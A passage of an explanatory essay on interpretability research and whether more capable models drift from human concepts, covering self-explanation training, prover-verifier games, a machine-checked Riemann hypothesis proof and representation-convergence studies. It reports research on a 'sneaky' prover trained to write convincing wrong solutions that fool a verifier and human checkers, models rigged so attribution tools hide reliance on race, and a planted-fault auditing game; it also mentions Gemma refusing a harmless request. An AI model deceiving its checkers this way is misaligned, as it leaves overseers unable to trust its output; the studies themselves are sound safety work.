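which is 69% after 10 guesses and more than 99% after 40. But Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance, close to the two-in-nine chance that the hidden number was one of those. A new word trained to mean "varied" made its guesses much more diverse and greatly improved its chances.

Both experiments taught a human concept to a model. To try teaching people one of the model's concepts, the researchers had Gemma score several of its own responses to each prompt, and trained a word on the difference between the best and the worst. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for responses that were "extremely not" good. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused and said it couldn't provide unsafe recipes.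 A reader might correctly guess from this that Gemma often gives its own refusals low scores, but the researchers did not test whether people learned anything.

One objection to coining new words is that existing words can describe any concept, if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues reply that conversation would be very slow if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. Words also combine easily, as in "houseboat". A new name reminds researchers that the model's idea of "good" may differ from theirs. But a name only lets people refer to a concept, and they still have to learn what it means.

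One way to learn what a model knows is to ask it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, and asked Gemma what they meant. Although Gemma had seen only example responses and no definitions, it described the word for wrong answers as indicating "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

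To check such descriptions, the researchers put them in the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the effect remained:

$$\frac{\text{score with the description} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{score in the training examples} - \text{ordinary score}}$$

For example, Gemma's ordinary responses averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for one-sentence answers averaged 1.2. A description that cut the average to 11.6 sentences would therefore score 75%. Across the seven concepts, the new words averaged 92%, full descriptions 83% and the best single-word synonyms 39%.

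Gemini, a stronger model, wrote the full descriptions after reading Gemma's answers to 12 questions, and may sometimes have picked up on how Gemma wrote instead of what Gemma said. Some descriptions also worked badly. The word that made Gemma overuse "like" scored 103%, but its description scored only 32%.

Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma to "give me a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models in ways people would not expect.

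The test is limited because a description can reliably control a model without telling a person anything useful. To find out whether the descriptions help people, researchers would have to ask people who have read them to predict what the model will do.

### Training a model to describe itself

Asking a model about itself works only if its answers are faithful, and ordinary training does little to reward a model for learning how it works inside. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a model to find the right answers, then trained a copy of it to give those answers when asked.

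One task used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B" at the end. The researchers removed the hint to see whether the model's answer changed, then trained the copy to predict the result, including the new answer. In a second task, the model completed a fact such as "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replaced some of its internal numbers with numbers from a similar sentence about Rome. The copy had to predict whether the completion would change, and to what.

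The table shows how often the full prediction was correct for the model Qwen3-8B.

| Model making the prediction | Effect of removing the hint | Effect of changing internal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

Training greatly improved the model's predictions. Before training, it predicted that its answer would change on only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the answer changed on about half of them. Qwen also learned to predict its own behaviour better than Llama learned to predict Qwen's, which Li and colleagues call privileged access.

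That advantage may come mostly from similarity between the explaining model and the model it explains. In a third task, models described what kinds of text activated particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge scored their descriptions against reference labels. The trained copy scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 40.1 for the best of several attempts by an untrained copy. But two close relatives, Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, did just as well, at 77.0 and 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74.1. Li and colleagues also found that models with more similar internal representations generally gave better explanations.

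A model can learn to explain itself from fairly little data. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy of Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure. Developers could therefore run a few careful experiments and use the results to train a model to answer many similar questions.

This could catch some unfaithful explanations that people now miss. For example, the loan officer that never mentioned religion might learn to report that deleting the sentence about religion would change its decision.

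But training changes the copy's own computations, so it describes the original model rather than itself. It also learns from existing interpretability tools, so it may repeat their mistakes. Li and colleagues warn that fluent self-descriptions could lead people to trust a model too much, and recommend checking them with other methods when the stakes are high. They did not test whether the explanations helped people understand the model.

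### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

Sometimes people only need to know whether an answer is right. In the 2024 paper *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models to write solutions that a weaker reader could check.

They first trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded only correct answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

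The researchers then trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller model, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept. As a "sneaky" prover, it tried to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept.

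Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. In the version that worked best, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

If a solution scores 0.6 above average, a helpful prover therefore gets a reward of 0.6 when the solution is correct and -0.6 when it is wrong. A sneaky prover gets the opposite rewards.

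The sneaky role addresses a weakness in simply rewarding reasoning that looks good. It gives the verifier polished but wrong solutions, so the verifier has to learn to spot errors even when the style is convincing. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool.

The training used only a small model as the reader, but people also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the ones the model wrote before training, and more of them were correct. But the model still solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

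The sneaky prover also improved. People caught fewer of its errors in later rounds, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A developer who uses this method also trains a model to write convincing wrong answers.

The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were again hard to read. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would fix both failures. If they can't be fixed, a reader could be too far behind a model for this training to help.

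The method also needs problems with known answers, which are easy to find in school mathematics and hard to find in research. And a solution can be easy to check without reflecting how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting a model reason in whatever way works best and then write a proof for others to check. Mathematicians now have an example of a proof that is easy to check and very hard to understand.

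### A proof that came before its explanation

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, have a real part of one half. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof discovered with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the release as 17 million lines of Lean code with no English paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument.

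Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why people can trust a machine-checked proof without reading it. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from basic axioms. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and those versions are unlikely to share the same bug.

A computer can also verify a valid proof of the wrong statement. Mathematicians therefore compared Alpöge's theorem with the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and found an exact match. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 files passed the checks and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared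 the proof correct.

Nobody had to understand the argument to do any of this. A much smaller example shows the difference between verifying a proof and understanding it. The first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, and a computer can verify a short algebraic proof of this. But someone who starts with one dot and builds larger squares by adding L-shaped borders of 3, 5, and then 7 dots can see why it is true, and may think of trying the same trick with cubes.

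The length of the proof was an obvious barrier to understanding it. At ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week, a person would need about 23 years to read 17 million lines. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that a team had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines by the end of November. Reading the shorter version at the same speed would take just over five weeks.

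More than 99% of the original length was therefore unnecessary. This is encouraging for people who hope to learn from AI, because the idea behind a huge first version may be much smaller. But a shorter formal proof isn't always clearer. In Lean, a single command can make the computer search for a series of steps, which saves lines but hides the steps from the reader. Datta expects that translating the proof into ordinary mathematics may take a while.

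Mathematicians have learned only a little from the proof so far. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge's statement lists some of the ingredients, including determinants, divisibility calculations, and theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. The proof uses a chain of these lifts, and Claude suggested making the chain's length the square root of a quantity $X$ in the argument. Alpöge admits to only limited mastery of some of the mathematics and plans to write a proper explanation. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft guide to the methods for other mathematicians, according to unwire.hk.

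These ingredients come from established mathematics, so experts have a starting point. But they can't tell from a list of ingredients whether Claude combined them in a new way, which is what they most want to know. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Terence Tao of UCLA said that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between existing fields.

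An earlier result on the zeta function was easier to learn from. Anthropic says Claude offered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, studied the work to understand the result and its relation to earlier research, while another employee and Claude produced a Lean version. With the Riemann hypothesis, the result was certain before anyone had finished explaining it, and that work is still in progress. The equivalent of the grandmasters' final round would be number theorists using the method to prove something new without Claude's help.

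## Whether more capable models move away from human concepts

People will find it easier to learn from a model that already uses roughly the same concepts as they do. If Olah's curve is right, models' concepts become more human-like until the models reach about human ability, and less human-like after that. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by comparing models with one another and, less often, with people.

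### Measuring what two systems treat as alike

Two networks store their representations in unrelated coordinates, so comparing them number by number is meaningless. Researchers instead compare which items each system represents as similar. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University calls this "measuring the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026).

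Suppose two models and a person compare three animals, with these invented scores between 0 and 1:

| Pair | Model A | Model B | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale and cow | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Whale and shark | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shark and cow | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both models put the whale closest to the cow, perhaps because both are mammals, while the person goes by shape. One common method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), ranks the pairs for each system and correlates the rankings. The models rank the pairs identically, so they score 1. The person swaps the top two pairs, so the correlation between the person and either model is

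$$1 - \frac{6\,(1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2)}{3\,(3^2 - 1)} = 0.5$$

Another method checks whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both systems. With one neighbour per animal, the models match on all three animals, but each model matches the person only on the shark and the cow.

Two models can agree perfectly with each other and not with a person, so evidence that models are becoming more alike does not show that they are becoming more like people.

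### The case for convergence

The alignment researcher John Wentworth developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that the structure of the world leads different systems to learn similar concepts. If it is right, models and people should share many concepts. For example, a gas contains far too many molecules to track, but its effects on distant things depend almost entirely on a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure. Any system that has to predict what a gas will do should therefore learn something like those summaries.

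*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways, and that this convergence is leading toward a shared statistical model of reality. In one experiment, Huh gave pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and the pictures' captions to 11 language models. Quanta Magazine reports that the similarity between the two kinds of model rose steadily as they became more powerful.

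This evidence is stronger when the models being compared were trained on different kinds of data. Two models trained on the same pictures might agree because both have learned the quirks of that collection. A model trained only on text and one trained only on images have fewer quirks in common.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explicitly states the further premise needed for a conclusion about people, that brains also reflect the shared representation. If they do, whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains. This premise could be false even if the hypothesis is right about models.

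### How model size can imitate agreement

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score as more similar even when they have nothing in common. One cause is width. Suppose two networks represent $n$ items with $d_x$ and $d_y$ numbers each, and the two sets of numbers are independent and standardised. The covariances between them should ideally be zero, but in a finite sample the expected sum of their squares is

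$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

Common similarity measures adjust for the size of each representation, but they still find some similarity between unrelated representations, and this false similarity grows as networks get wider relative to the number of items.

Depth has a similar effect. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

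Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and repeating the whole comparison many times. They find the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, and rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

If the real score is 0.40 and $\tau$ is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.20.

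The correction greatly weakened the evidence from measures of overall layout. With one such measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. It stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are coming to agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those items are.

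Others dispute how to read this result. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, warns that the Platonic hypothesis may mistake spurious correlation for genuine representation. This worry is weaker for nearest neighbours, whose trend survived the correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in whether they are local or global. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that correcting the best match across layers can itself remove the global trend, so global convergence remains an open question.

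### Agreement on categories but not on details

The remaining agreement on nearest neighbours may also be fairly crude. The original test used only 1,024 pictures, so the nearest neighbour of a photo of a car might be the only other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million items. In a collection that large, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption that mentions the same make of car for a language model.

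As the collection of items grew, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still overlapped by 35% to 62% in the larger collections. When the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items, agreement between the vision and language models held steady. The two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

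Captions leave out much of what a picture contains, but this may explain only part of the gap. When Koepke and colleagues wrote longer captions, the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The agreement between vision and language models, measured by representational similarity analysis, was still only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models.

They also found that the trend does not continue in newer language models on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where recent models score higher than older ones without matching the vision model any better. The trend partly continues on two tests closer to plain text prediction.

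This is a serious problem for the Platonic hypothesis, but a smaller one for people who hope to understand models. A system that has only read about cars and one that has only seen them may differ because of what they learned from, rather than because either has inhuman concepts. Six language models from different families agreed closely with one another, even about the order of items within a category. Models that all learned from human writing could organise concepts in a shared way that people would recognise, but none of these comparisons included people.

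### Scientific models that agree and are wrong

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicted that AI would diverge from humans more in theoretical concepts than in everyday ones, so scientific models are a better place to look for divergence. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took chemical formulas as text, and others took atoms' 3D positions. Among the models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones had representations closer to the best model's.

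Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven independently trained materials models that all developed the same periodic organisation of chemistry, one already familiar to chemists. The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict this. However, many of the models learned from energies calculated with density functional theory, a standard approximation to quantum physics, so their agreement may partly reflect a human theory they learned to reproduce.

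Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave the models large molecules unlike the materials most of them had trained on, nearly all performed badly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information and had lost the same details.

The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules accurately with a representation unlike those of the other good models, but it performed worse than competing models on a broader set of molecules. So several ways of representing the same thing may work on a narrow task, but some of them may fail on a broader one.

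### Vision models and the primate brain

Comparisons between vision models and brains show a rise and fall much like the one Olah predicted. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes a benchmark based on recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps to recognise objects. Researchers fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response to an image from a model's internal activity, then test the formula on new images.

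The predictions improved as models got better at ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph. At about 70% accuracy, the best models explained roughly half the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, more accurate models explained less.

Linsley and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared hundreds of models with a second set of recordings. Of these models, 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of the four, EVA-02 (2023), predicted the neurons' responses about as well as MobileNetV3 (2019). There is little other evidence on models that outperform people.

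The researchers also asked people to highlight the parts of an image that mattered for recognising the object, and compared these with the pixels that most affected each model's decision. The match again improved and then worsened. Some accurate models relied on backgrounds or watermarks, which are odd cues for recognising an object but still familiar human concepts.

Both measures have weaknesses. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that very different vision models fit recordings of the human visual cortex about equally well. Under the linear method, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, so the test can do little to distinguish good models from better ones. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), trained models and models with random weights sometimes predicted brain responses equally well. The pixel comparison uses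 the kind of tool that Adebayo found unreliable.

Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested human understanding more directly in 2023. They showed people images that activated a unit in a vision model strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine models, neither larger size nor more training data made the units easier to interpret. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, the clearest model in Olah's comparison.

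The climb Olah noticed therefore seems to have stopped there, at least for single units. But a unit that responds to several ordinary concepts is also hard to interpret, so this result could come from superposition rather than unfamiliar concepts.

The trend also varies within vision. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compared 25 image generators with people's sense of what looks natural. Larger generators tended to match people more closely on cast shadows and the direction of light, but not on reflections.

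Developers can also counteract the decline. When Linsley and colleagues trained models to rely on the parts of an image that people had highlighted, the models made more human-like decisions and better predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons. The researchers attribute the divergence to what developers currently train for, and think vision models could still learn more human-like strategies.

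### What language models make of birds and furniture

People consider some members of a category more typical than others. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used classic psychology studies of this effect to test more than 40 language models on 1,049 items in 34 categories.

They grouped the items by how close together they lay in each model's representations and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 in their best layers. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

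The models did much worse on typicality. For most models, the correlation between human ratings and the model's representations was below 0.2. A model might group robins and penguins with birds but place penguins as close to "bird" as robins.

This apparent difference in concepts is based on correlations computed from static embeddings, which a model looks up before its first layer. The low scores show that typicality is mostly missing from these embeddings. They are weaker evidence that the model lacks it altogether, because later layers could still compute that a robin is a typical bird.

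Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by adding two costs. The first is complexity, the amount that knowing an item's category reveals about which item it is. For $N$ items in categories of sizes $N_c$, this is

$$\log_2 N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_c N_c \log_2 N_c$$

Eight animals in two groups of four have a complexity of $3 - 2 = 1$ bit. The second penalty is how widely the items in each category are spread out. The models' groupings look more efficient than human categories on the combined score.

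Part of that advantage may come from how the models' groups are formed. The spread depends on distances between embeddings, and the grouping method is designed to keep those distances small. Human categories aren't formed this way, so they would tend to look inefficient on this measure even if people compressed what they know just as well.

### Which design choices make a model more human-like

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, avoided choosing a layer by giving models a test much like one people had taken. They asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions about 128 everyday objects, such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or a car. They used each model's answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, so that objects the model judged similar were close together. They then measured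 how well this arrangement matched one based on 4.7 million human judgments.

Models differ in many ways at once, so the researchers looked at each design choice alone and then estimated its effect with the others held constant.

| Design choice | Considered alone | With the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | More human-like | Strongest positive effect |
| Width of the residual stream | Correlation 0.54 | Positive |
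| Width of the MLP layers | Correlation 0.40 | Positive |
| Longest text the model can handle | Correlation 0.35 | Positive |
| Number of parameters | Correlation 0.45 | No clear effect |
| Amount of training text | Correlation 0.33 | No clear effect |
| Number of attention heads | Correlation 0.52 | Negative |
| Training on images as well as text | No clear effect | Negative |
| Vocabulary size | No clear effect | No clear effect |

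Larger models were more human-like, but mostly because they tended to be wider and to have the other helpful features. The comparison is observational, since nobody trained the same model with only one choice changed. Training to follow instructions might also improve a model's test results more than its concepts. A model that often fails to answer the question asked will produce a muddled map of the objects, even if it represents them much as people do.

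Studdiford and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, which scores 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, a broad reasoning test. Several open models that scored much lower on it matched the human judgments better. FastText, a much older system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, also did well. A decline among the most capable models would fit Olah's curve, but one model is too few to establish it.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about training in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected 25.9 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments and measured how much probability each model gave to those responses. Models trained only to predict text got better at predicting the responses from one generation to the next. Further training to follow instructions, reason or process images made the predictions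 worse, and for instruction-following the decline was larger in newer generations of Qwen models.

The two studies measure different things. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. A model trained to reason correctly will give "10 cents" a low probability and so predict people's answers badly, even if its concept of a price is not unusual. Binz and colleagues found some of the largest losses in reasoning tasks, and they suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the human biases that earlier models had picked up.

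Training can also work in the other direction. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, predicted people's behavior better even in experiments it had not seen. A developer who wanted a communicative system could use a similar model to anticipate a user's mistakes and a separate model to produce correct answers.

More capable models are not consistently closer to human judgments. *CogGym* (2026) compares model and human judgments on a collection of tasks. On text tasks, GPT-5.2's answers explained 51% of the variation in average human answers, about the same as the older GPT-4o's at 52%. On image tasks, GPT-5.2's explained 47% and GPT-4o's 30%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest text score of the Claude and GPT models, at 55%, compared with a human reference of 93%.

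### Human concepts inside a chess model

In chess, researchers can compare a grandmaster-level model's internal representations with concepts that human players have named. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that chooses moves without searching through possible continuations. They trained probes to detect six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, from the activations in four of its 18 layers.

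In layers 2 and 5, the probes' accuracy reached about 85%. By layer 15, it had usually fallen to between 50% and 65%, and guessing would give about 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking.

A more ordinary explanation for the drop is that the last layers have to produce a move, and a network that has used a knight outpost to choose its move may not need to keep representing the outpost. Other researchers have found that different layers of language models hold different kinds of information, and that some chess networks look ahead to later moves. Late layers could represent many ideas that any player would recognise, such as the opponent's likely reply, and still fail a test for knight outposts.

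High accuracy in the early layers is also ambiguous, because these layers are close to the description of the board. A probe might detect an outpost from the positions of the pieces even if the model doesn't use the concept. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network would help to tell whether the accuracy reflects the model's use of the concept or only the positions of the pieces.

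The probes also limit what the study can establish. One of the three kinds was a small neural network that read the numbers for every token in a layer. It had more information than the simpler probes but did worse, scoring 62% on knight outposts where the best simple probe scored 84%. The information was evidently there, but the more complex probe failed to detect it. A low score in layer 15 could likewise mean that a probe missed information that was present.

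The researchers then tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. For knight outposts, the best probe's accuracy fell from 84% to 72%. They see this as a sign that the model memorised patterns instead of learning principles, and the model also plays this variant far worse than ordinary chess. But the probes were trained only on ordinary positions, so they may have learned cues that accompany an outpost in ordinary games and are missing in the variant.

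Most importantly, the study compares early and late layers of one model, whereas Olah's curve compares weak models with strong ones. A beginner-level network might show the same drop. The AlphaZero study tests the pessimists' claim more directly, because it looked for unfamiliar ideas in a superhuman system, but grandmasters seem to have learned some of the ideas it found.

### Results that would favour one side

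Many of these tests could not detect the fall at the end of Olah's curve. When researchers ask a model whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car, they score its answer against human answers, so no model can be superhuman at the task. Any system that makes fewer mistakes will get worse at predicting human mistakes, so that decline doesn't show that models are moving away from human concepts. Growing agreement among models isn't evidence for either side unless researchers also compare the models with people.

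A better test would follow one series of chess networks from beginner strength to far above the world champion's. Researchers could find the directions that represent human concepts in each network, remove them and measure how much worse it plays. This would show whether the network relies on a concept, which a probe cannot show. They would also have to check that other parts of the network had not compensated for the loss.

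If removing human concepts did less damage as the networks grew stronger, that would support the pessimists, especially if strong players could not learn to use whatever had replaced them. If the damage stayed as great well above human level, the optimists would have their best evidence so far. They could also accept a decline if players learned the new concepts with a reasonable amount of study, because those concepts would then soon become familiar.

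The same test on scientific reasoning would matter more, since the pessimists' argument is strongest there. The test requires access to a model's internals. Shani and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5 and Claude because outside researchers cannot get their embeddings, so for now only the companies that build the most capable models can run the test on them.

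## What each position would have researchers do

Experiments on how models' concepts change as the models improve have only begun, so researchers have to choose their projects before the results come in. People who treat interpretability as an engineering target want to build it into larger models, measure it and eventually require it. People who expect models' concepts to diverge from human ones want methods that would still work when nobody can follow a model's reasoning, or want developers to stop before that point.

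### Bigger readable models

If models are opaque only because nobody trained them to be readable, the next step is to train larger models to be readable. OpenAI's sparse-circuits researchers and Guide Labs are both trying to do this. The OpenAI team hopes eventually to have a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, and Guide Labs hopes to extend its list of concepts into the millions.

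A company that uses a hundred times as much computation on each model will lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. But a readable model doesn't have to be the one that customers use. Researchers could train a sparse model to explain one dangerous behaviour of an ordinary model. They could also keep readable models for decisions such as loans, where unexplained errors are harmful and modest ability is enough. How widely readable models can be used depends on whether the extra computation they need grows or shrinks as models get larger. Both groups could measure this by training matched pairs of models at several sizes.

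### Testing how well people know a model

Developers publish accuracy scores for new models, and they could publish a score for understanding too. One simple version would ask people to predict a model's answers to new questions, before and after they study its explanations. If they are right with probability $p_0$ before and $p_1$ after, the explanations have removed this share of their errors:

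$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

A rise from 70% to 85% would mean that the explanations removed half of the errors.

But people can predict a model well without understanding it. A model whose answers match whatever people already believe is very easy to predict. One example is the reporter that imitates human judgment in ARC's vault scenario. The test therefore needs cases in which people's expectations are wrong and the researchers know the truth.

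Chris Olah's former team at OpenAI had a way to create such cases, which Evan Hubinger describes in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. In the "auditing game", one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then uses interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the network's mistakes. A plausible explanation of the network doesn't count unless it identifies the change. The game can only include faults that somebody thought to plant, so success at it would be weaker evidence that researchers could find faults involving concepts people lack.

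### Readability as a condition of release

Sengupta and colleagues suggest that once developers can measure interpretability, buyers, certifiers and insurers can demand it, as well as regulators. A hospital could require in its contract that the vendor trace high-stakes decisions to particular circuits. A certifier could repeat the same intervention on every new version of a model to check that a circuit still does what it did before. An insurer could examine how easily the circuits that matter for safety break.

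A vendor whose sale depends on an explanation has a reason to make it reassuring. Sengupta and colleagues call the result "explanation theater", a compelling account that passes an audit but fails under scrutiny. They cite work on SHAP, a popular tool that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's decision. Developers can rig a model so that SHAP attributes its decisions to harmless inputs when its decisions depend on a sensitive one, such as race.

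Their remedy is to accept only causal evidence collected by third parties. An auditor would change a circuit and check whether the decision changes as predicted. Companies may refuse these audits to protect trade secrets. To address this, Sengupta and colleagues point to "bounded opacity", which gives each institution only the access its role requires.

No leading model could pass such an audit today, so a general requirement would either ban the leading models or become a paperwork exercise. Starting with loan scoring and similar tasks would be more realistic, because readable models for those tasks already exist.

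### Learning from models instead of delegating to them

People could also aim to learn more themselves as models improve. Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine a "meta-model" trained on a project's whole history, including its code changes, failed experiments and internal discussions. Researchers would talk to it, and it would point out patterns they had overlooked, adapting its explanations to what they already knew.

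One objection is that a conversation, unlike a circuit diagram, leaves nothing for other people to examine. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a report at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, which people can correct. The report would give other researchers something to debate, but it may not be faithful, because the model under study wrote it. Researchers would still need experiments to check the claims that matter.

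Olah has a more radical version, called microscope AI. Developers would train a model only to predict, never let it act, and look inside it for what it had learned. People would then use that knowledge themselves. For example, linguists would get everything the network behind Google Translate had learned about languages, rather than only its translations.

Olah agrees that microscopes are unlikely to compete with agents, which act on their own. Hubinger replies that a coalition with very good interpretability tools and a large lead might be able to rely on microscopes for quite some time, perhaps long enough to work out how to align agents. Developers have since invested heavily in agents, so such a coalition looks further off than it did in 2019. The closest thing to a working microscope is the AlphaZero study, in which four grandmasters learned some new ideas about chess.

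### Getting knowledge out without sharing concepts

Tools for inspecting a model's internals help only if people can learn the concepts the tools reveal. Researchers who expect those concepts to have no short translation into human terms need methods that don't require one.

The best-known attempt, ARC's research on eliciting latent knowledge, found no reliable way to train an honest reporter. ARC's fallback is much less ambitious and only flags predictions that arise in an unusual way. A flag can be useful even to someone who doesn't know what triggered it, as long as it doesn't appear all the time.

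Researchers could also search for a model's concepts without starting from a list of human ones. The AlphaZero team did this, and Guide Labs' model learns about 101,000 unlabelled concepts alongside its named ones. Without labels, it is hard to distinguish a concept from an accident of training. The AlphaZero team's teaching test is one way to do so, because it checks whether a second AI can learn the concept, even if no person recognises it.

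People could then give the concept a placeholder name and start asking about it, as in the work on invented words. Kim and colleagues imagine a chess model that introduces "super_chess_37" and designs puzzles around it. But the AI student in the chess study was an earlier version of AlphaZero. People may still be unable to learn a concept that such a similar system learns easily.

### AI systems that interpret stronger ones

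If people cannot interpret more capable models unaided, they could have AI systems do some of the interpreting. Hubinger's hope that an "amplified" overseer could understand models past human level depends on this.

Model diffing, a method Olah's team was developing, would reduce the overseer's work by listing the differences between two models' concepts. If a new model shared 95 of every 100 concepts with one that people had already studied, the overseer would have to explain only the other five. Hubinger would also compare successive snapshots of one model during training, so that an overseer could see it changing.

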